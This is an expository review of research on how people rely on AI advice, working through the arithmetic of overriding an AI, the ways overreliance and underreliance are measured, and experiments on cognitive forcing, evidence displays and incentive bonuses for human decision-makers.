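A loan officer who tries to learn where the AI goes wrong has only a small sample of each kind of case. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time for every kind of applicant, and she remembers three cases of each of ten kinds. There is about a 25% chance that, for at least one kind, the AI was wrong in two or more of the three cases she remembers. She might then start overriding it for those applicants, even though it is just as accurate for them as for everyone else. If she tracked only the AI's overall accuracy, she would be making one estimate from 30 cases instead of ten estimates from three cases each.

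### A reviewer who does worse than the AI

Suppose an AI chooses between two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 90. A reviewer checks them all. She corrects 5 of the 10 errors but also overrides 9 of the 90 right answers, which leaves 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right. If she had accepted every answer, she would have had 90 right with no effort.

This reviewer has some skill, since she overrides half of the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones. A wrong answer is therefore five times as likely to be overridden as a right one. But right answers are nine times as common. Overriding improves accuracy only if

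share of wrong answers overridden ÷ share of right answers overridden > number of right answers ÷ number of wrong answers

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 9. The reviewer would break even if the AI were right about 83% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers if she accepts everything | Right answers after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 78 |
| 80% | 80 | 82 |
| 90% | 90 | 86 |
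| 95% | 95 | 88 |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6 |

The table assumes that she spots errors equally well whatever the AI's accuracy, but she may get worse as the AI improves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that errors are harder to detect in more capable systems because their outputs are more convincing.

Both standards favor accepting the AI's answers here. By Bayes' rule, an answer the reviewer doubts has only a 5 in 14 chance (36%) of being wrong. If she overrides it, she is neglecting the base rate, which is the AI's overall accuracy. Judged by results, accepting everything gives 90 right answers and reviewing gives 86.

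She can accept every answer without knowing the figures that Bayes' rule requires, which are the AI's accuracy, how often she doubts its right answers, and how often she doubts its wrong ones. But whoever recommends that she accept every answer has to know that the AI is more accurate alone than with her corrections.

Ignoring a model can also be ecologically rational. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study of retail managers who treat customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more information, so managers who followed the model whenever the two disagreed would have done worse on average.

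### When always accepting fails

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose the AI's ten errors are all approvals of loans that will default, each losing the bank $10,000, and that refusing a good applicant loses it $1,000. Accepting everything loses $100,000. Reviewing loses $59,000 (5 × $10,000 for missed errors plus 9 × $1,000 for wrong overrides), even though it produces more errors. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, reviewing is better whenever a missed error costs more than 1.8 times as much as a wrong override.

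If costly errors are also rare, she won't learn this from experience. When an AI makes one such error in 1,000 cases and each error costs $1 million, accepting every output loses an average of $1,000 per case. But she has an 82% chance of handling 200 cases without seeing one of these errors.

The AI's errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants are self-employed and account for nine of the ten errors. The AI is then right for 79 of the 80 salaried applicants but only 11 of the 20 self-employed ones. With the reviewer's usual rates of correct and incorrect overrides, the results are:

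| What she reviews | Salaried (80) | Self-employed (20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| Everything | 71.6 | 14.4 | 86 |
| Only self-employed applicants | 79 | 14.4 | 93.4 |

The best of these policies is still a shortcut, because she checks one fact about each applicant and ignores the rest of the file for most of them. But she can't identify that policy from the AI's overall accuracy of 90%. She also needs enough cases to tell a real weakness from chance. If the AI were equally accurate for everyone, it would make nine or more errors in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 20 self-employed applicants, whereas two errors in three cases could easily be bad luck.

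A rule that has worked for months can also fail because the cases change. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of problem by training a model to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever on artificial data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The model was right 95.0% of the time on that data but only 73.2% of the time on data with about equal numbers of each disease. A program that always answered "dengue" would have scored about 90% on the first set and 33% on the second. Someone who accepted all the model's answers because of the 95% figure would get about 27 of every 100 new cases wrong. If the reviewer from the earlier example checked an AI with this accuracy, the share of right answers would rise from about 73% to about 79%.

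A person who accepts everything is unlikely to notice such a change, because she never compares the AI's answers with anything else. Comparing them with her own judgment may not be enough if the AI has already influenced it. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answers. As they worked with the dengue-heavy model, they became more likely to guess dengue even before seeing the advice for that patient. With a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, they became less likely to do so. The researchers decided to examine changes over time only after preregistering the study, so this finding needs a separate test.

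### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers usually ask people for a first decision, show them the advice, and then ask for a final decision. The following invented figures are for a person who alone would be right in 80 of 100 cases, working with an AI that is right in 90 of them. Each case again has two possible answers.

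| First decision | AI's advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Her final answer matches the AI's in 93 cases, but in 78 of them she had already given that answer before seeing the advice. Ibrahim et al. and von Felten et al. both point out that agreement can't show reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start.

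Only the 22 cases in which they disagreed are informative. She switched to the AI's answer in 15 of them, or 68%, a figure researchers call the switch fraction. It doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, so von Felten and colleagues use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

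relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Here relative AI reliance is 12/16, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 3/6, or 50%. Subtracting each from 100% gives an underreliance rate of 25% and an overreliance rate of 50%.

Other researchers calculate these rates differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten looked only at the advice and the final decision, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that asks whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Raees and Papangelis themselves define overreliance and underreliance as shares of all initial disagreements. For the person in the table, the choice of formula makes a large difference:

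| What the researcher counts | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions only, for wrong and right advice separately | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 90 (4%) |
| Harmful outcomes as a share of all initial disagreements | 3 of 22 (14%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Harmful outcomes for each kind of disagreement separately | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

Two of these methods suggest that she relies on the AI too much, and one suggests that she relies on it slightly too little. The 70% includes four cases in which she would have given the same wrong answer without any AI. Comparing "overreliance" across experiments is therefore risky unless they used the same formula. (The formulas that Raees and Papangelis print also contain an error. Their version of relative self-reliance has the same expression above and below the line, so it always equals 1.)

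For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's number:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who values a house at $200,000, sees an AI's estimate of $240,000 and settles on $230,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

Reliance is harder to measure in conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may not make a separate decision before seeing the chatbot's answer, and that they can accept part of an answer and reject the rest. They suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's text people keep in their final version, and judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted. Judging by results has the problem Fok and Weld raised about loans, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

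Measures based on disagreement can count a reasonable decision as a mistake. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, the advice shown was right half the time with both models, but relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the dengue-heavy one. Relative self-reliance was 0.58 and 0.75, respectively. The researchers suggest that people noticed the dengue-heavy model's systematic errors and stopped following its advice. But the instructions had said that dengue was very rare in Europe, while many of the patients in the experiment had it. A participant who refused to switch to dengue was using the base rate she had been given, as Bayes' rule requires, yet if the patient did have dengue, the measure counted her refusal as underreliance.

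### Too much reliance or too little discernment

A person can lose accuracy by overriding the AI too often, too rarely, or the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Raees and Papangelis cite a 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues that proposes a decision-theoretic framework for measuring reliance. Such a framework compares the person with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information.

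The reviewer who ended with 86 right answers can illustrate how a comparison of this kind separates the two problems. Suppose that eight of the 100 files contain a visible contradiction, such as a payslip that doesn't match the stated income, and that the AI is wrong in seven of them. Nothing in the files reveals its other three errors.

| Reviewer | Cases overridden | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
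| Makes the best use of the files | 8 | 96 |
| Overrides as often as the real reviewer, but chooses the cases as well as possible | 14 | 90.4 |
| The real reviewer | 14 | 86 |

The best reviewer overrides only the eight files with a contradiction. She corrects seven errors and spoils one right answer, which leaves 96 correct answers. If she has to override 14 files, she picks the other six at random. Nearly all of those were already right, so her average falls to 90.4. This loss of 5.6 comes from overriding too often. The real reviewer also overrides 14 files but ends with 86 correct answers, and the further loss of 4.4 comes from choosing the wrong files to override.

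Each loss needs a different remedy. Telling her how accurate the AI is might persuade her to override it less often, but it wouldn't help her notice the payslips. Even the best reviewer would fall four answers short of a perfect score, which doesn't count against anyone because the files don't contain enough information to get those four right.

Working out what the best reviewer would do is difficult because the researcher has to know which clues each file contains and how well they predict the AI's errors. This is feasible in an experiment but much harder in a bank, where a clue the researcher overlooked might have justified some of the overrides.

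### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can object that bounded rationality fits any behavior, since the officer can be said to have a low aspiration level if she accepts a recommendation at once and a high one if she studies it for an hour. The grid that Kaur and colleagues used has a version of this problem, because its "surviving" corner could accommodate a result they hadn't predicted.

Gigerenzer and Brighton make a similar complaint about the heuristics-and-biases tradition. Researchers have used representativeness to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of reds and why basketball fans expect a scoring streak to continue. A label that explains both expectations doesn't rule anything out. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that representativeness can be measured, so nobody needs to define it in advance. That is a reasonable answer if researchers measure representativeness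 separately from the judgment they want to explain.

In 1998, Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested availability, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people how often various letters appear in different positions in words. They also measured how many examples people could recall in a fixed time and how quickly the first one came to mind. Neither measure predicted the frequency judgments, so availability failed to explain them.

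The objection also applies to Gigerenzer's own approach. Gigerenzer and Brighton list ten heuristics that people use, some with variable search and stopping rules, and admit that researchers are far from fully understanding how people choose among them. A researcher who is free to choose the heuristic after seeing the data can explain almost any result.

To make a testable claim about the loan officer, a researcher has to state three things before the experiment:

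| What to specify | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of acceptance | One reason that supports the recommendation is enough | Officers read such a reason and still reject the recommendation |
| Order of search | From the top of the screen down | Eye tracking shows that officers usually start elsewhere |
| Stopping point | The first reason that meets the standard | Officers usually continue reading after it |

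The researcher could then put a clear contradiction in different places on the screen, with supporting reasons everywhere else. Officers who follow the rule in the table should notice the contradiction if it comes first but miss it if it comes second. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe another rule, in which people stop once two cues point the same way. Officers who follow that rule should notice the contradiction if it comes second but miss it if it comes fifth. Officers who read everything should notice it anywhere.

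Officers may have different standards, but a researcher who adjusts an officer's assumed standard after every decision can match all the data. A fairer test is to estimate each officer's standard from half of her files and use it to predict her decisions on the rest.

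## Designs for people who will not read everything

If people stop at the first satisfactory answer, a designer can try to change what they see or do before they stop. Kaur and colleagues ask how to present information to people who "will satisfice and never pay attention to all of it". The loan officer's bank could hide the recommendation until she has formed her own view, replace it with reasons for and against the loan, pay her for decisions she makes herself, or have her do part of the analysis.

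### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

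Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had few carbohydrates and a similar flavor, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested four substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. The researchers tested three forcing designs:

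| Design | What happens before the person sees the suggestion |
|---|---|
| On demand | The person has to click a button to ask for it |
| Update | The person makes a first choice alone, and can change it afterwards |
| Wait | The person waits 30 seconds while a message says the AI is processing the image |

The researchers compared these with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, one of which added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone.

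People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. These designs also mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those more motivated to do effortful thinking, rather than the people who most needed help.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found that evaluative AI did not produce better decisions overall than ordinary explanations. In the meal experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. If a delay makes people reject 9 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions but also 3 points more of the right ones, the two effects cancel out.

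Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The difference may lie in the task, since someone who has to look at a plate for 30 seconds will probably notice the pasta, but can't tell whether a patient will become violent by looking at a file for that long.

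A milder kind of forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with solutions suggested by an AI. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions, although better than no explanation, were less effective than complete ones. That makes sense for a task like finding a path, where a person can check a complete route by adding up its links. If some links are hidden, she has to work harder and is missing information she needs for the check.

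Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, tested whether discussion adds anything when people already decide first. Their 153 participants, who had all been admitted to a graduate program themselves, predicted applicants' chances of admission. One group worked alone. Another made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with a feature attribution, and then made a final one. A third group set a slider for how much each attribute, such as grades, counted for or against the applicant. They then saw the AI's figures next to their own and argued about the differences with a chatbot. The AI could also change its mind about an attribute:

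AI's new opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI's old opinion + *S* × person's opinion] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, as the system rates it. If *S* equals 1 − *U*, the AI moves halfway toward the person.

| | Advice after a first decision | Advice and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed | 65% | 47% |
| Right predictions not followed | 29% | 32% |
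| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |

Discussion significantly reduced overreliance and changed underreliance little. But Ma and colleagues chose difficult cases on which the AI was right only half the time, so people would have lost nothing by ignoring it. Those who discussed the cases did not do significantly better than those who worked alone. If people followed a more accurate AI's right predictions as often as they followed right ones in this study, and likewise for wrong ones, discussion would improve accuracy until the AI was right about 86% of the time and reduce it beyond that.

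The 65% also overstates how far the AI misled people, because it includes wrong answers they had already chosen before seeing the advice.

### Evidence for and against each option

A person who decides first still compares her answer with a single recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving the recommendation out. In his framework, evaluative AI, the system narrows the options to the likely ones. The user picks an option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. A doctor might learn that diseases A and C are the most likely, and then ask for the evidence against A. She has to weigh that evidence herself, because the system gives her no recommendation to accept.

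Two experiments on this idea reached different conclusions. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. According to Kornowicz, people who saw evidence for every option made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation or an explanation alone, took no longer, and used the evidence more often. People who had an explanation without a recommendation tended to ignore the explanation and work from the features of the house. The researchers attribute this to the effort of connecting the explanation to the three price levels.

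Evidence could also mislead people, and many followed it when it was strongest for a wrong price level. Leaving out the recommendation does not remove the model's errors, because the model also supplies the evidence.

Kornowicz found no improvement in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 characteristics of four real people, one person at a time, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. The pay was £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. To measure accuracy, Kornowicz used the Brier score, the average of

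(estimated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The AI alone scored 0.178.

| What the group saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
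| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups' scores did not differ significantly overall, and neither did their reported effort. Every group with evidence took significantly longer than the groups without it. In the evaluative group, 63% of people opened the evidence on both sides every time.

The evaluative design may have done harm. The group that used it scored about three standard errors worse than the recommendation group, though picking out the best and worst of five groups to compare exaggerates the gap.

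One reason may be that with only two options, every point for one is a point against the other. The "evidence for and against" was therefore a single SHAP chart split in half, with a written version underneath. This format left out the total that a recommendation of 70% gives, so people had to add up all 20 contributions themselves or go by the longest bars. Miller intended his framework for infrequent, high-stakes decisions, and he illustrates it with a diagnosis among several diseases, where evidence against the leading option can direct a doctor to another disease.

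### Documents instead of explanations

Evidence can also come from outside the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, gave a certainty score, and was wrong on half of them. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used, which appeared on the same screen. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

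| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Written explanations led people to read fewer documents, but they did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, right or wrong. If declining a wrong verdict counts as correct, all three groups chose correctly 68% to 70% of the time. Skipping documents may have been a sensible shortcut, since the explanations quoted or summarized the relevant passages and people could still check the documents if something seemed off. One participant wrote that the explanations helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

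In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably made them easier to consult. Participants also had five minutes for each claim and little else to do.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence supports good decisions, but everyone in the experiment had access to it. They would have needed a group without the documents to find out how much the documents helped. People could also turn down a verdict without consequence, because choosing "More research" committed them to nothing. A loan officer who postpones a decision still has to make it later.

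In the pilot study, the wording of the task strongly affected what people read. Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true. Participants read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether participants would use the AI's verdict. The first question might have been the better design for a system meant to produce accurate decisions.

### Feedback on the user's own reasoning

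In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that has the user supply the reasons. They built a simulated trading platform with 31 investment funds and asked 21 people to manage a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Each participant used two assistants, in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell when the participant pressed a button. With the other, the participant wrote a plan and the reasons for it, and a language model inserted comments into the text, for example that two chosen funds overlapped. The researchers instructed this assistant to avoid recommending particular funds, though it occasionally did.

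| | Recommendations | Comments on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent (minutes) | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Funds looked at, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

Writing a plan doubled the time. The portfolios became slightly more diverse by country, but not by industry. The number of countries varied so much from person to person (a standard deviation of 5.9 for the commenting assistant) that the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report only descriptive statistics. Satisfaction is a poor measure of how good the decisions were, because the researchers invented the fund prices.

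In the interviews, several people said the comments mostly confirmed their plans, and one admitted to having looked for sentences that did. People who had already worked out a detailed plan got little from the comments, while undecided people got more. This is a problem for any design that has people decide before they see advice. The more thought someone has put into an answer, the less willing she may be to change it, so advice can come too late as well as too early.

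Eleven of Reicherts and colleagues' participants preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments, although the comments took more work. The online workers in Buçinca and colleagues' study had disliked the more demanding designs. Most of Reicherts and colleagues' participants were experienced investors the researchers found through their own networks, and they may have enjoyed thinking about the task.

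### Paying people to solve it themselves

Holstein and colleagues left the advice as it was and changed the pay. To offset the effort in the accept-or-solve rule, they add a bonus θ, which a person earns if she solves the problem herself and gets it right. Solving is then worth

P_H × (γ + β + θ) − β − λ

and she should accept the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The last term disappears when θ × P_H = λ, or θ = λ/P_H. Her expected bonus then exactly covers her effort, and she accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as accurate as she is.

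The person from the earlier example (80% accurate, with 6 points for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 1 point of effort) should get a bonus of 1/0.8 = 1.25 points for each right answer she works out herself. This raises the AI accuracy at which she accepts its answers from 70% back to 80%, so she now solves every problem herself when the AI is right 75% of the time. Over 100 decisions, her employer pays 80 bonuses, or 100 points, to avoid five errors. Spending 20 points to avoid an error is worthwhile for a large loan but perhaps not for a misfiled email.

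The formula assumes that the employer can tell whether she solved the problem. If she can see the AI's answer, click "solve" and enter the same answer, her expected payoffs per decision are:

| What she does | Payoff in points |
|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 3.50 |
| Solves the problem honestly | 4.00 |
| Claims to solve it and copies the AI | 4.44, minus the effort of a click |

Copying pays best, and it leaves the errors where they were.

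To test such bonuses, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 online workers five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to follow that answer or classify the image themselves. People usually did better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten, and about as well on the remaining ten. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each pay scheme.

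| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly | None | 3p on every image | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Followed the AI directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
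| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people followed the AI directly. The dynamic bonus also directed people's effort toward the images that carried a bonus, where they followed the AI 10% of the time, compared with 45% on the other images. Where people usually beat the AI, direct acceptance fell from 22% to 13%, a reduction in overreliance as Holstein and colleagues define it.

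Some participants gamed the static bonus. One wrote that they would solve an image to get the bonus even if the AI's recommendation was correct. The 45.4% in the table overstates this gaming, because someone who honestly recognizes a distorted dog will also give the AI's answer whenever the AI is right.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the paper suggests. The dynamic group outperformed the baseline by 0.09 standard deviations overall. With 60 people in each group, that gives a *t* statistic of about 0.5, a difference chance could easily produce, but the paper reports 5.04. Its method of weighting participants seems to have made the sample look far larger than it was. By the same calculation, the 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is suggestive at best. The fall in direct acceptance is large enough to survive this correction.

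Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points on images that carried a bonus and by 1.0 on images that didn't. Because only the first gain was significant, Holstein and colleagues also argue that the bonus worked by targeting effort, but the two gains are practically the same.

People given the dynamic bonus were the most accurate, but they also reported a higher mental workload and finished fewer images within the time limit. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person for the dynamic bonus, compared with 16.3 for the baseline and 17.0 for the static bonus.

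### A moderate amount of work

Kaur and colleagues found that their control group, which had to write code, gave more accurate answers. They infer that explanation tools should be "optimally effortful", requiring enough work to keep people engaged but not so much that they give up. They suggest combining interactive features with writing code, and helping people frame a question before they explore instead of just showing them results. They also recommend looking at designs that draw attention to uncertainty and imperfections.

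They present this as a hypothesis, and it rests on a group that differed from the others in several ways besides effort. It would also take a lot of time at that group's pace. The control group spent about 15.5 minutes longer on the five questions than people with tools and got about 0.85 more of them right, which is about 18 extra minutes for each additional correct answer.

Some later work is relevant to parts of the proposal. Participants in Reicherts and colleagues' study had to put their plans into words, which is close to framing a question. This doubled the time they took, and the benefit was uncertain. *AI Watchdog* cites a more encouraging study, in which an AI broke a data analysis into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit. Users became better at checking and steering the results. But the AI did the breaking down, so the design may have helped by making checks easier rather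 than by making users do more work.

A direct test would give everyone the same charts and vary what they must do to see them. One group would see the charts immediately, a second would first type a question or a prediction, and a third would write the code that draws them. If Kaur and colleagues are right, the second group should be more accurate than the first and at least as accurate as the third, in much less time than the third. The type of work would matter too. The loan officer is thinking about the applicant when she writes down what she expects the model to do without the missed payment, but not when she searches menus for the right chart, as the What-If Tool's users did.

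### Why the results conflict

Most of these designs have the person consider a second answer or piece of evidence before she settles on the AI's answer, such as her own first guess, a reason for another option, a source document or a plan she has written. The bonus instead gives her a reason to look for one herself. The result depends on whether she can use the second answer or evidence to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

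That would explain some of the conflicting results. People can check a claim about windmills against a document about windmills, and they can see in a photograph what is on the plate. But they can't confirm from a SHAP bar whether someone earns more than the median, and their first guess about a patient's future violence may be no better than the AI's. In both Kornowicz's experiment and Warren and colleagues', nearly two-thirds of people opened all the evidence they could, so the results differed less because of whether people looked at the evidence than because of what they could learn from it.

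This explanation is incomplete, because Le and colleagues also used a model's own evidence and it improved people's decisions about house prices. They gave people six features to consider instead of 20 and showed some of the evidence from the start, and either change could account for the difference. An experiment that varied these two things separately could show which one mattered.

The studies also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Buçinca and colleagues' main result is about wrong suggestions, Holstein and colleagues' is about how often people follow the AI directly, and Reicherts and colleagues' is about the spread of a portfolio. A design can do well on any of these without producing more right decisions in the time available. The fairest comparison would give users of an ordinary display the same extra time. If the officer waits 30 seconds on each of twelve applications,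 she loses six minutes she could have spent phoning the employer of the one applicant she had doubts about.

This supports demanding effort only on some cases, as the dynamic bonus does. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study by Ma and others that did something similar without paying anyone. The system showed its recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct, and otherwise gave just the explanation. People thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice. Such a system depends on identifying which cases the AI gets wrong, so if its confidence scores were badly calibrated, people would put their effort into the wrong cases.
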